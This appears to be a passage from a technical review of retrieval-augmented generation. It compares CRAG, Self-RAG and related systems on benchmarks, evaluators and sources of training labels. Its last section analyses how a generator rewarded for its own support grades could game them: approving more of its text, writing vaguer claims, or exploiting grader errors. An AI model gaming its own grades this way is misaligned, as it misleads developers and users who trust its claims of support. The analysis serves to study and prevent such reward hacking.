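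On PopQA, the evaluator judged the retrieved results correctly 84.3 percent of the time. ChatGPT scored 58.0 percent with a plain prompt, 62.4 when told to think step by step, and 64.7 with worked examples. The evaluator had trained on thousands of PopQA questions and ChatGPT had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model is better at judging relevance in general.

The two models may also have been judging different things. The evaluator's training labels came from page titles, while ChatGPT was prompted to judge whether the passage had "exact information to answer the question". Suppose the question is about Henry Feilden's occupation and the passage, from his own page, covers only his family. Going by the title, the passage counts as relevant, but ChatGPT should answer no. If Yan and colleagues also used titles to score the test, they would have counted that correct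 answer as a mistake.

*Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG* (Jeong, 2025) also found that training can make a small evaluator competitive. Fine-tuning raised the precision of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.13 to 0.78, comparable to that of a 70-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of approved passages that are relevant, so it doesn't measure how many relevant passages the evaluator rejects.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used SHAP to estimate how much each input token raises or lowers the CRAG evaluator's score. The token "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 with Feilden's own page, but lowered it by 0.280 with a passage about cell biology. For "Who directed Titanic?", the first part of the film's name lowered the score by 0.459 even though the passage was correct.

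Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mostly matches names. It could plausibly have learned this from page titles, but he examined only nine question–passage pairs, three for each action. Results on 40 questions about people's religion offer some further support. The evaluator chose "correct" more often than any other action, yet the system answered only two of the questions (5.0 percent) correctly. The passages may have been about the right people without mentioning their religion.

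The evaluator also had trouble outside PopQA. It classified 88.3 percent of ARC-Challenge questions as ambiguous, so the system rarely chose one source over the other. Yalavarthi attributes this to the evaluator's training on questions about named subjects. His thresholds may also have contributed, because he kept the PopQA values, whereas Yan and colleagues used a narrower middle range for ARC-Challenge.

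A better label might record whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. *ECoRAG* (2025) compresses the retrieved documents, checks whether the compressed text is enough for a correct answer, and adds more text if it isn't. For a question about religion, this check should reject a page that never mentions religion. But it still runs before the answer is written, so it can't detect a sentence that misrepresents the page.

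### How much CRAG improved the answers

Yan and colleagues tested all four systems below with the released 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG generator. In the combined system, CRAG prepares the text and Self-RAG's tokens choose among the drafts. The measures are the same as in Asai and colleagues' tests:

| System | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
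| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| CRAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Both combined | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

CRAG's clearest win over Self-RAG is on PopQA, the dataset that supplied the evaluator's training labels. The differences on ARC-Challenge are small enough to be due to chance. Self-RAG did better on biographies, perhaps because it chooses among drafts after each sentence, while CRAG selects its text once. Plain RAG's scores are a poor baseline for some tasks. It scored 39.0 on true-or-false health claims, which is worse than guessing and suggests the generator often failed to answer in the required form.

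Web search gave CRAG information that Self-RAG didn't have. When Yan and colleagues added web results to Self-RAG without CRAG's evaluator, its PopQA score rose from 54.9 to 57.9. The web results therefore account for 3.0 points of the combined system's 6.9-point lead over Self-RAG, and the other 3.9 come from how CRAG selects and prepares the text.

Other PopQA tests show which part of that preparation matters most:

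| Version | CRAG | Combined with Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.8 | 61.8 |
| Always uses both passages and web text | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Doesn't filter the retrieved passages | 54.2 | 52.2 |

Choosing among the three actions scored only about 2 points higher than always using both sources. Filtering the passages added 5.6 points to CRAG and 9.6 to the combined system. Without filtering, the combined system did worse than Self-RAG alone. The evaluator seems to have been more useful for cutting irrelevant text than for deciding when to search the web.

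#### The 2026 reproduction

Yalavarthi used the original evaluator with a different generator, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. Without web search, this version of CRAG scored 54.4 percent on PopQA, compared with the 54.9 that Yan and colleagues had reported for CRAG with ordinary Llama 2. Yalavarthi's plain RAG baseline scored 51.4, but it used only the top passage, so some of CRAG's 3.0-point lead may come from having more passages. On ARC-Challenge, CRAG scored 85.2 and the baseline 84.8.

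Accuracy varied widely between actions:

| Action | Share of PopQA questions | Accuracy without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

The evaluator evidently separates questions the system tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. But Yalavarthi goes too far in calling 78.1 percent a 26.7-point improvement over the baseline, because the baseline's 51.4 percent covers all the questions, including the harder ones.

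He then added a free Wikipedia search for the ambiguous cases. Accuracy on those cases rose from 19.3 to 23.0 percent, about 14 more correct answers, but accuracy on the whole test fell to 53.2 percent, about 17 fewer. The system must therefore have answered about 31 fewer of the other questions correctly, though the search shouldn't have affected them. Yalavarthi doesn't explain the loss, and he ran each test only once. The reproduction confirms that the evaluator works with another generator, but it provides no evidence that adding the search helps overall.

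### Why Self-RAG collapses on an untuned model

Yan and colleagues also ran Self-RAG's procedure on ordinary Llama 2, which had not been trained on reflection tokens. The procedure scored 29.0 on PopQA, compared with 50.5 for plain RAG and 54.9 for CRAG on the same model.

Ordinary Llama 2 never learned to make Self-RAG's judgements, so this result doesn't show that those judgements are weak. The software still ranks drafts by the probability of tokens such as "fully supported", but those probabilities mean almost nothing on this model. A comparison of the judgements themselves would use the trained generator. With that generator, Self-RAG beat plain RAG on all four tasks.

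The collapse does show that Self-RAG isn't portable. To move it to a newer model, a developer has to train that model on the annotated data, while CRAG's evaluator can stay as it is. A developer also can't move the tokens to a closed model that offers no suitable training or access to probabilities.

Researchers sometimes use prompts to imitate reflection tokens instead of training a model to produce them. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, compared Self-RAG and Corrective RAG using Llama 3 70B as the generator for both. On ordinary questions from a benchmark named CRAG, which is also the abbreviation for Corrective RAG, Corrective RAG had an exact-match score of 54.1 and Self-RAG had 51.4. They don't describe training the 70-billion-parameter model on reflection tokens, so their Self-RAG was presumably a prompted version. If so, the 2.7-point difference is evidence about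 two procedures for checking passages, not about learned tokens.

### Checking the answer after writing

An evaluator that runs before writing and one that runs after it can catch different faults:

| Fault | Relevance evaluator, before writing | Support evaluator, after writing |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is about the wrong subject | Can reject it and search again | Can reject a sentence that the passage doesn't support |
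| The sentence contradicts a good passage | Can't detect it | Can flag the sentence |
| Two passages contradict each other | Misses it if it scores them separately | May approve either version |
| The passage is false | Usually misses it | Misses it if the sentence agrees with the passage |

Self-RAG's tokens cover roughly the first two rows. Its support token applies to one passage at a time, so it can't reveal a conflict between passages either. Hossain and colleagues designed a system to handle such conflicts. An evaluator extracts the answer that each passage supports, and the system measures how much the passages disagree. It then answers, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

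On questions with unreliable or conflicting evidence, Hossain and colleagues estimate that 34.8 percent of their system's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3 percent for Corrective RAG and 52.1 percent for Self-RAG. They used human checks to adjust the 34.8 percent figure. Their system also declined to answer 39.2 percent of questions, compared with 25.1 percent for Corrective RAG, which probably explains part of the improvement.

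In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report the most detailed recent test of using a separate model for the support token's task. They give the passages, question and finished answer to an "observer", a language model that didn't write the answer. The observer generates no text. Instead, a probe averages the observer's internal states over the answer's tokens and estimates the probability that something in the answer lacks support.

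The probe was trained on 15,090 human-annotated answers from the RAGTruth benchmark and tested on 2,700 others. AUC here measures how well a check ranks unsupported answers above supported ones. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsupported with the share of unsupported answers that the check flags.

| Check | AUC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.239 | Not comparable |
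| MiniCheck, which tests whether the source supports the answer | 0.663 | 0.577 | Not comparable |
| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe reading Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe reading Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

The same 3-billion-parameter model gave much better judgements through the trained probe than when asked for a verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, though, and a better one might narrow the gap. They also don't compare the probe with Self-RAG's support token, which a generator learns through training, so whether the probe is better than a trained reflection token is unknown.

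Their probe worked on answers from six models, including GPT-4, so one support evaluator can serve several generators. Leaving a generator's answers out of training lowered the AUC by no more than about 0.02. However, all six generators date from 2023, and the default cut-off worked badly on the two that seldom made unsupported claims. About 10 percent of those two generators' answers contained an unsupported claim, and the probe's F1 on their answers was only about 0.40. An operator with a more reliable generator would need to choose a new cut-off.

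A support evaluator can also trigger another search. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a system for a scientific facility that scores each draft and searches up to two more times if it finds too little support. Before searching again, it tries to fix simple failures with a self-critique, which takes less compute. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) describes a system for legal documents that uses one grader to check that passages support each statement and another to check that the answer addresses the question. These graders do much the same jobs as Self-RAG's support and usefulness tokens.

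### Do separate judges make separate mistakes?

A separate evaluator is most useful when its errors differ from the generator's. Suppose each wrongly approves 200 of 1,000 unsupported sentences. If their errors are independent, about 40 of the 1,000 get past both, but if their errors are identical, the evaluator catches none of the 200 that the generator approved.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether models are more lenient towards their own answers. They altered one fact in each set of passages, such as changing a 48 percent rise in basketball attendance to 35 percent. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, and then all three checked every answer against the original passages.

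Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers almost as often as the other two judges did. The difference was −0.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.7 to +1.7). Each comparison used the same answer, so differences in how well the models wrote can't explain the result.

But Selvam and Ghosh don't test an important kind of shared error, in which the generator and the judge misread the same passage. Their generators mostly repeated the altered passages accurately, and the judges had different passages to compare them with. In Self-RAG's answer about *The Lie*, the generator misread the passage itself, and another copy of the same model might misread it in the same way.

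In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B filled in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and then judged whether evidence supported them. It judged its own additions more leniently than DeepSeek-V3 judged them, but showed no such bias towards another system's additions. The two judges agreed only moderately overall, so DeepSeek-V3's verdicts aren't a perfect standard.

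Using a different model to evaluate retrieval is a sensible precaution, but it may still make the same mistakes as the generator. CRAG's evaluator differs from Self-RAG's generator in design and training labels, but if it mainly matches names, it could still approve a passage about *Lying* for a question about *The Lie*.

### What the checks cost and what they leave to inspect

Yan and colleagues measured the average time per PopQA question:

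| System | Time per question | Estimated computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.363 s | 26.5 teraflops |
| CRAG | 0.512 s | 27.2 teraflops |
| Self-RAG | 0.741 s | 26.5 to 132.4 teraflops |
| Both combined | 0.908 s | 27.2 to 80.2 teraflops |

Self-RAG can use up to five times as much computation as plain RAG because it can write five drafts. CRAG writes only one answer, which saves more computation than its small evaluator uses.

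These figures exclude retrieval and data preparation, so CRAG uses more resources than they show whenever it has to search the web. In Yalavarthi's reproduction, the evaluator returned "ambiguous" or "incorrect" for 45.6 percent of PopQA questions. In the original design, each of those questions would require calling ChatGPT, searching Google and fetching several web pages, which could easily make CRAG slower than Self-RAG.

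Checking after writing also adds delay, which depends on how thorough the check is. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe needs one pass through the observer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, reports that extracting each claim from a draft and searching for evidence roughly doubles generation time. This kind of check also can't verify a true claim if the document collection lacks evidence for it.

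Separate evaluators are easier to audit. An operator can test one on labelled answers, keep it fixed while changing the generator, and run an improved version on stored answers. Researchers can also test Self-RAG's support token on stored sentences, but retraining the generator changes its judgements as well as its writing. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for checking answers against their sources, lets developers switch detectors by editing a configuration file.

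Some evaluators' judgements are also easier to check than others. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, when judges flagged an error, the passage they cited as evidence was one of the altered ones 94.0 to 98.5 percent of the time, so a person could quickly check the flagged error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) similarly traces each claim back to the retrieved text. The probe gives only one probability for the whole answer, so an auditor would still have to find the fault. *GSAR* (2026) criticises earlier support checks for producing a score without specifying what the system should do about it.

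Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, offer a compromise between built-in and separate judges. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B. Before the model writes, one adapter judges whether the passages can answer the question. Another estimates the risk that each finished sentence is unsupported, and a third finds citations.

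A developer can retrain or replace one adapter without changing the generator's own weights, which Self-RAG doesn't allow. But the adapters depend on the Granite model and may share its blind spots. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that another adapter, which estimates whether an answer is correct, isn't meant for other models' answers. Their citation adapter can work on any model's answers, so a developer could keep it after switching to another generator, but would then have to run Granite as a separate model.

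## Where else can the training labels come from?

The best source of labels depends on the token. Labels for when to search can come from the generator's own right and wrong answers, without a teacher. Those answers can't show whether a passage supports a sentence, because a correct answer may have come from memory, so support labels still require a person or a model to compare the two texts.

Self-RAG trained its critic on GPT-4's labels for all four kinds of token, then used the critic to label the generator's training data. Later systems have changed the critic, replaced some of its labels with other evidence, or trained a model to search without any judgement labels.

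### A critic for another field

The most direct change is to repeat Self-RAG's procedure on text from another field. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) did this for medicine in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* and called the result Self-BioRAG. GPT-4 labelled 5,000 medical instructions, and a new critic trained on those labels then annotated a collection of about 122,000. Jeong and colleagues dropped examples where the critic produced a token that wasn't on the list of reflection tokens, but this filter doesn't catch listed tokens that are wrong for the example. About 85,000 examples remained.

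They also tested Self-RAG's original critic on medical text. The table shows how often each 7-billion-parameter critic agreed with GPT-4, with Asai and colleagues' results on general text for comparison:

| Judgement | Self-RAG's critic, general text | Self-RAG's critic, medical text | Self-BioRAG's critic, medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 93.8% | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance | 80.2% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
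| Support | 93.5% | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Usefulness | 73.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |

The mix of cases differs between the two fields, so the first column is only a rough guide. Even so, the old critic's agreement on support was more than 20 points lower in medicine, and retraining recovered only 6 of them. A 13-billion-parameter critic reached 77.2 percent. The medical generator therefore learned from support labels that differed from GPT-4's in about a quarter of cases. The table measures agreement with GPT-4, so it can't show where GPT-4 itself is wrong about medicine.

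Jeong and colleagues started from Self-RAG's trained generator because this worked better than starting from Llama 2. That generator had already learned the old critic's judgements, so theirs may have inherited errors from both critics.

Self-BioRAG 7B averaged 46.5 percent across three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, and Self-RAG averaged 37.8 percent. But Self-RAG searched Wikipedia, while Self-BioRAG searched medical papers, guidelines and textbooks. Jeong and colleagues also gave Self-RAG the medical documents for one of the three sets, the medical part of the general knowledge test MMLU. Its score on that set rose from 45.7 to about 48.0 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for Self-BioRAG.

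Removing the reflection tokens lowered Self-BioRAG's average by only 1.3 points. Then removing the medical documents, retriever and training data, one after another, lowered it by another 6.0 points in total. The order of removal affects how much each part appears to contribute, but the medical material evidently mattered more than the tokens.

Self-BioRAG's Retrieve token also led to some poor decisions about when to search. It triggered a search on only 8 to 12 percent of the questions in each set. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the system scored 42.1 percent with the token and 47.2 percent when it searched every time. On the other two sets, it scored higher with the token.

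### Labels that come with the data

Some datasets already record which passages are relevant, so a developer can use those labels instead of a critic's judgements. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Open-RAG* for questions that require facts from two documents. They kept Self-RAG's critic and its 150,000 training pairs, and added 28,000 examples made from 16,000 questions in HotpotQA, whose annotations identify the relevant passages.

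Open-RAG's generator reads passages in sets, which lets it combine facts that Self-RAG would have to find in one passage. A simple rule turns the annotations into labels for each set. Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born, passage A names the director, and passage B gives her birthplace:

| Passages in the set | Relevance label | Support label |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Relevant | Fully supported |
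| A and an unrelated passage | Relevant | Partially supported |
| Two unrelated passages | Irrelevant | None |

The first row is sound because the reference answer follows from A and B together. The second is doubtful because neither passage in that set mentions the birthplace, so "no support" would be closer to Self-RAG's instructions. The rule also depends only on the passages, not on the answer. Since every answer here is a reference answer, these examples don't train the generator to mark down a wrong answer written from two good passages.

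Open-RAG was nevertheless much better than Self-RAG at questions of this kind. Both systems below use Llama 2 7B as their base:

| Dataset | Self-RAG | Open-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| MuSiQue, exact match | 22.1 | 41.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | 24.6 | 51.5 |
| PopQA, accuracy | 54.9 | 58.3 |

Open-RAG also has a modified architecture, in which each token passes through two of eight small added modules. Without that modification, it still beat Self-RAG by 21.7 points on HotpotQA and 17.9 on MuSiQue, so most of the gain came from the training data. The MuSiQue result is more persuasive because Open-RAG didn't train on that dataset. But much of the gain could have come from practice with two-document questions rather than from the support labels, and Islam and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

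#### Questions about images

Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) mix several sources of labels in *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering*. Their system, ReflectiVA, answers questions about pictures, such as who designed the palace in a photograph. It combines an image reader with Llama 3.1 8B and has Retrieve and relevance tokens but none for support or usefulness.

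| Label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Search | The question belongs to one of two datasets built around an encyclopedia |
| Don't search | The question belongs to a general collection of instructions about images |
| Relevant or irrelevant, for a passage from the right article | A first model, trained on GPT-4's labels |
| Irrelevant, for a passage from another article | Random choice from a page about something else |

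The first model does the job of Self-RAG's critic. It learned to judge relevance from about 85,000 examples, then labelled passages for the final training set of about 5.4 million examples from the two encyclopedia datasets. GPT-4 worked from captions instead of images, so a poor caption could have misled it. Its prompt also included the correct answer, which makes a useful passage easier to recognise.

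Labelling whether a question needs a search according to which dataset it came from takes almost no effort, but any question in the general collection that needs an encyclopedia gets the wrong label. The model could also learn to recognise each dataset's style of question instead of the need for a search. Cocchi and colleagues' main tests can't detect this, because both test sets contain only questions that need an encyclopedia. Always searching scored within 0.2 points of using the learned token on both sets.

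The relevance labels clearly helped:

| Version | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Retriever's top passages instead of relevance tokens | 29.3 | 29.9 |
| A single model trained on Llama 3.1's labels | 30.7 | 28.5 |

The last row is close to a direct comparison of label sources, but it also drops the two-stage training. The tests don't include Self-RAG because it handles only text.

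### The generator's own results

A developer can test whether the generator needs passages by having it answer with and without them. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" The generator answers "Paris" unaided, but answers "Versailles" after reading a passage about the royal court. The retrieval label should be "no", because the passage made the answer wrong. Self-RAG's instructions to GPT-4 use this same question as an example of "yes".

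| Without passages | With passages | Retrieve label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | No |
| Wrong | Right | Yes |
| Right | Right | No, unless the user needs a source |
| Wrong | Wrong | Undecided |

Many questions fall into the last two rows. In Marina and colleagues' results for Natural Questions, 363 of 500 answers were right both times or wrong both times, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the passages helped for those questions.

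Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Routing RAG*, get more information from each question by measuring the probability of the correct answer. They also give the generator a chance to write down what it knows before it answers:

1. The generator writes five short passages from memory, and the retriever finds five in Wikipedia.
2. The generator reads each passage in turn, and the software records the probability it then gives to the reference answer.
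3. The software takes the five passages with the highest probabilities. If most of them came from the generator, the label is "self". Otherwise, it is "Wikipedia".

The majority decides, so a question can get the label "self" even if the most helpful passage came from Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues labelled 53,042 examples from Self-RAG's training data this way, without a teacher or critic, using three generators: Llama 2 7B Chat, Phi-3.5 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B. About 47 percent of the labels were "self".

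#### Why the comparison needs care

Letting the generator write passages from memory changes many of the labels. In a trial with Llama 2, it changed the preferred source for 16 percent of Natural Questions items and for more than 30 percent of examples in three other datasets. When Wu and colleagues left the generator's passages out of the labelling, the trained model searched on 96 percent of test questions instead of 64 percent, and its average accuracy fell from 64.8 to 61.0 percent.

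A simpler baseline took its labels from the probability of the correct answer with and without retrieval. With Llama 2, it searched on 86 percent of questions and scored 59.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent when the same model always searched. Labels from the generator's own results therefore don't guarantee a useful Retrieve token.

These labels can also go out of date during training, because fine-tuning changes what the generator can answer. Wu and colleagues deal with this by testing the finished model on the training questions again and storing which source worked better for each. When a new question arrives, the software finds the 30 most similar stored questions, judged by the model's internal states, and computes

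*score = p(Wikipedia token) × share of the 30 that did better with Wikipedia*

With Llama 2, the system searches if the score is above 0.1. If the token's probability is 0.4 and 6 of the 30 cases did better with Wikipedia, the score is 0.4 × 6/30 = 0.08 and the system doesn't search. If 12 of the 30 did better, the score is 0.16 and it does. An operator can inspect and correct the stored cases, but not a judgement that exists only in the generator's parameters.

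#### How it compares with Self-RAG

Wu and colleagues used AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well each system predicts whether a Wikipedia passage will help more than the generator's own passage. Across PopQA, TriviaQA, PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, Self-RAG averaged 0.497 and their system 0.570, though Self-RAG was slightly ahead on ARC-Challenge. Self-RAG's average isn't surprising, since its labels had a different purpose, but 0.570 is not much better than guessing.

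The effect on accuracy was modest too. These are the results for the same trained Llama 2 model with and without the choice of source:

| Dataset | Always searches | Chooses a source | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 56.8 | 56.6 | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 66.4 | 89% |
| PubHealth | 68.9 | 73.0 | 40% |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 63.0 | 29% |

All the gains are on the two datasets where the model often relied on its own knowledge. Some of the improvement may come from writing that knowledge out before answering, which the version that always searches doesn't do.

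Comparing results avoids a teacher's opinions but introduces other errors, some of them from lucky guesses. A generator that guesses at random on true-or-false claims, with and without passages, will be right only without them in a quarter of cases, and each of those cases produces a meaningless "no". Comparing ten passages per question should reduce this problem. The labels also depend on the retriever, because a "no" may only mean that it failed to find the right passage, so a developer who installs a better retriever should make the labels again.

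Computer code suits this approach because existing programs supply the correct completions. In *Repoformer*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) train a code-completion model to predict whether retrieving other code from the same project would improve its output. They report that skipping unhelpful retrievals made the system as much as 70 percent faster without making its completions worse.

### Written reasons instead of single tokens

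A reflection token records only a verdict, whereas *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (2024) has the model write out its reasons too. The model first judges whether the retrieved documents are relevant to the question and explains why. If none is relevant, it answers from memory. Otherwise, it chooses which documents to use and picks out the key sentences as evidence.

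Written reasons would make some errors easier to spot. For the question about who wrote *The Lie*, such a model might write that the passage is relevant because it names Sam Harris as the author of *Lying*. A reader could see from this that the titles don't match, which the labels "relevant" and "fully supported" didn't show. Software can also check that each quoted sentence appears in the document.

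But a model can quote a sentence accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and its explanation may not be what led it to its answer. A developer also has more to check, because one written judgement can contain a correct verdict, a poor reason and an irrelevant quotation. Written reasons take longer to generate than a token and don't directly provide a single probability that the software can weigh against others, so an operator who wants Self-RAG's adjustable support weight would have to add a score.

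### Critics that identify the fault

Self-RAG's "no support" label covers several faults that need different remedies:

| What went wrong | Example from Self-RAG | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is about the wrong subject | Harris's *Lying* for *The Lie* | Search again |
| The sentence contradicts a good passage | Rory Tapner still running Coutts | Rewrite the sentence |
| The sentence adds something the passage lacks | Sergei Bodrov's birth in Moscow | Delete the addition or find a source |

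A separate label for each kind of fault would let the system choose a remedy to match. It would also make labelling harder, since the critic would have more categories to confuse and fewer examples of each.

In *RAG-Critic*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a critic to guide the system's workflow. They aim for corrections that depend on the error and for on-policy assessment, which means judging what the model itself produces. Such a critic can be exposed to mistakes that were rare in the reference answers given to Self-RAG's critic. However, the developer has to keep running it, and its judgements can still be wrong.

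### Rewarding only the final answer

A model can also learn to search without labels for any of these judgements. *Search-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that alternates between reasoning and searching. The model writes a query between special markers, reads the results, and can search again before it answers. It outperformed RAG baselines that used the same retriever and training data, with an average relative gain of 41 percent for one base model and 20 percent for another. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise trains a model to reason and search without examples of the reasoning steps.

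*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts reinforcement learning with Self-RAG's approach, which depends on high-quality demonstrations that are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning needs only questions whose answers a program can check. The model also learns from its own searches, including bad ones, whereas the searches in Self-RAG's training data were made with the reference answer available.

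The drawback is that a correct answer earns the reward however the model arrived at it. *ReSearch* uses a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model makes these four attempts:

| Attempt | Answer | Supported by what it retrieved? | Reward | Reward minus average |
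|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a good passage and uses it | Right | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Finds nothing useful and answers from memory | Right | No | 1 | +0.5 |
| Misreads a good passage | Wrong | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| Accurately reports a false passage | Wrong | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |

Training encourages the first two attempts equally, although only one has a source for its answer, and discourages the last two equally, even though one of them reported its source faithfully. Over many questions, reading good passages should still increase the reward when the model can't answer from memory. For familiar facts, the reward doesn't favor using evidence over memory.

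A model trained this way also has no support token, so an operator can't give support more weight, set a threshold for it or see which sentences the model would mark as doubtful. The operator can add a separate support evaluator, but its judgements won't have affected how the model learned to read and write.

### Which source suits which token

The choice of label source for the Retrieve token depends on the purpose of searching. If the aim is to answer accurately with fewer searches, labels should come from the generator's own results, and the developer should regenerate them after changing the generator or the retriever. If users need a source even for facts the generator gets right without searching, a teacher's judgement about the kind of request is more suitable, because labels based on the generator's own results would teach it to skip those searches.

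Relevance labels can come from datasets that identify the useful passages. Where no such dataset exists, a teacher model that is given the correct answer is a reasonable substitute, as in ReflectiVA. The training data should include near misses, such as another passage from the same article or a book with a similar title, because random passages are too easy to reject.

Usefulness is the safest judgement to leave to a teacher, because most disagreements over it have little effect on which text Self-RAG chooses. Answer correctness would be a poor replacement for the teacher's label, because the usefulness token isn't meant to measure correctness.

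Support labels are the most expensive. People should judge at least some of the generator's own sentences against the passages it used, especially in a specialised field such as biomedicine, where Self-BioRAG's critic often disagreed with GPT-4. A developer could produce more examples cheaply by editing passages that people have already checked, as in the proposed tests with altered *Walking Dead* passages. Each edit determines the correct label, so these examples don't need a teacher model.

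## What happens when the generator is rewarded for its own support grades?

If a generator earns a training reward for grading its own text as supported, it can raise the reward by approving more of its text, even if that text is no better supported. Asai and colleagues don't train Self-RAG this way, but their software uses the generator's grades to choose among its drafts, which creates a weaker form of the same problem.

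### Selection without a reward

Self-RAG's generator learns its support tokens by copying the critic's labels. It may rate support too highly because some of those labels were too high, but its training doesn't reward it for giving higher ratings than the critic did.

The pressure arises when the system runs. Suppose the generator writes five drafts that their passages don't support, and has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that it approves at least one is

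*1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41*

If the generator wrongly approves a draft, the search favours that draft over those it graded correctly. Suppose each draft has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly approved. For biographies and short factual questions, Asai and colleagues added five passages from a web search to the usual five, which gives ten drafts, one per passage. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrongly approved is 65 percent. If the same feature fools the generator in every draft, the chance stays at 10 percent however many drafts there are.

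Selection also inflates the scores of acceptable drafts. Suppose five drafts are equally well supported, but their support scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.12 too high on average, because the software tends to pick the draft whose support is most overestimated.

This effect is limited because the software chooses among a few drafts and never changes the generator's parameters, so the generator's grading doesn't become more lenient as it answers more questions. A training reward would remove that limit because it would change the parameters.

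### Four ways to raise a self-assigned grade

Suppose a developer continues training Self-RAG's generator by reinforcement learning, and uses the probability of "fully supported" as the reward. Self-certification, the generator's approval of its own text with no outside check, would then determine what it learns. Four changes would increase the reward:

| Change in the generator | Example | Is the sentence supported? | Is the answer better? |
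|---|---|---|---|
| Writes better-supported text | Takes the *Walking Dead* date from the passage instead of misremembering it | Yes | Yes |
| Copies or makes vaguer claims | Writes that season 7 came out "in the 2010s" | Yes | No |
| Relies on superficial matches | Uses a passage about *Lying* to name the author of *The Lie* | No | No |
| Approves more | Marks a wrong date "fully supported" | No | No |

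The developer wants only better-supported text, but a generator rewarded for its support grades could also raise them by being vague. A more accurate grader wouldn't prevent this, because a vague sentence can deserve its high grade. Self-RAG's results show how saying less can raise a factuality score. On biographies, the 13-billion-parameter version scored a point lower than the 7-billion-parameter version. Asai and colleagues attribute such reversals to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter, precisely grounded text.

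The generator can earn higher support grades by writing text that superficially matches the retrieved passage. This exploits mistakes the grader already makes, so it is a risk with any imperfect grader. The generator can also learn to grade more leniently, but only if training can change the parameters that produce the grades.

To see why, let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes sentence y, and s(y) the support grade it gives that sentence. The average reward is the sum of p(y) × s(y) over all possible sentences. After a small training update, it changes by approximately

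*the sum of [change in p(y)] × s(y) + the sum of p(y) × [change in s(y)]*

The first sum is the effect of writing different sentences, and the second is the effect of grading the same sentences differently. With a separate, fixed grader, the second sum is zero. In Self-RAG, the same parameters determine both p and s, so training can increase either.

Changing the grades may also be much easier than improving the writing. A model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. If training adds 3 to the raw score of "fully supported" everywhere and leaves the answers unchanged, a probability of 0.60 for that token becomes 0.97 and a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.69.

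The developer could treat each grade as a fixed number when calculating the update, which removes the direct incentive to change it. But the grades could still drift, because updates that change the writing also change parameters used for grading. And if the support token is part of the output that earns the reward, reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write whichever token scored well. Grading with a frozen copy of the generator would stop this drift, but the generator could still earn high grades by copying or writing vaguely, and it could learn to exploit the frozen copy's mistakes.

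### When a model's grade is its reward

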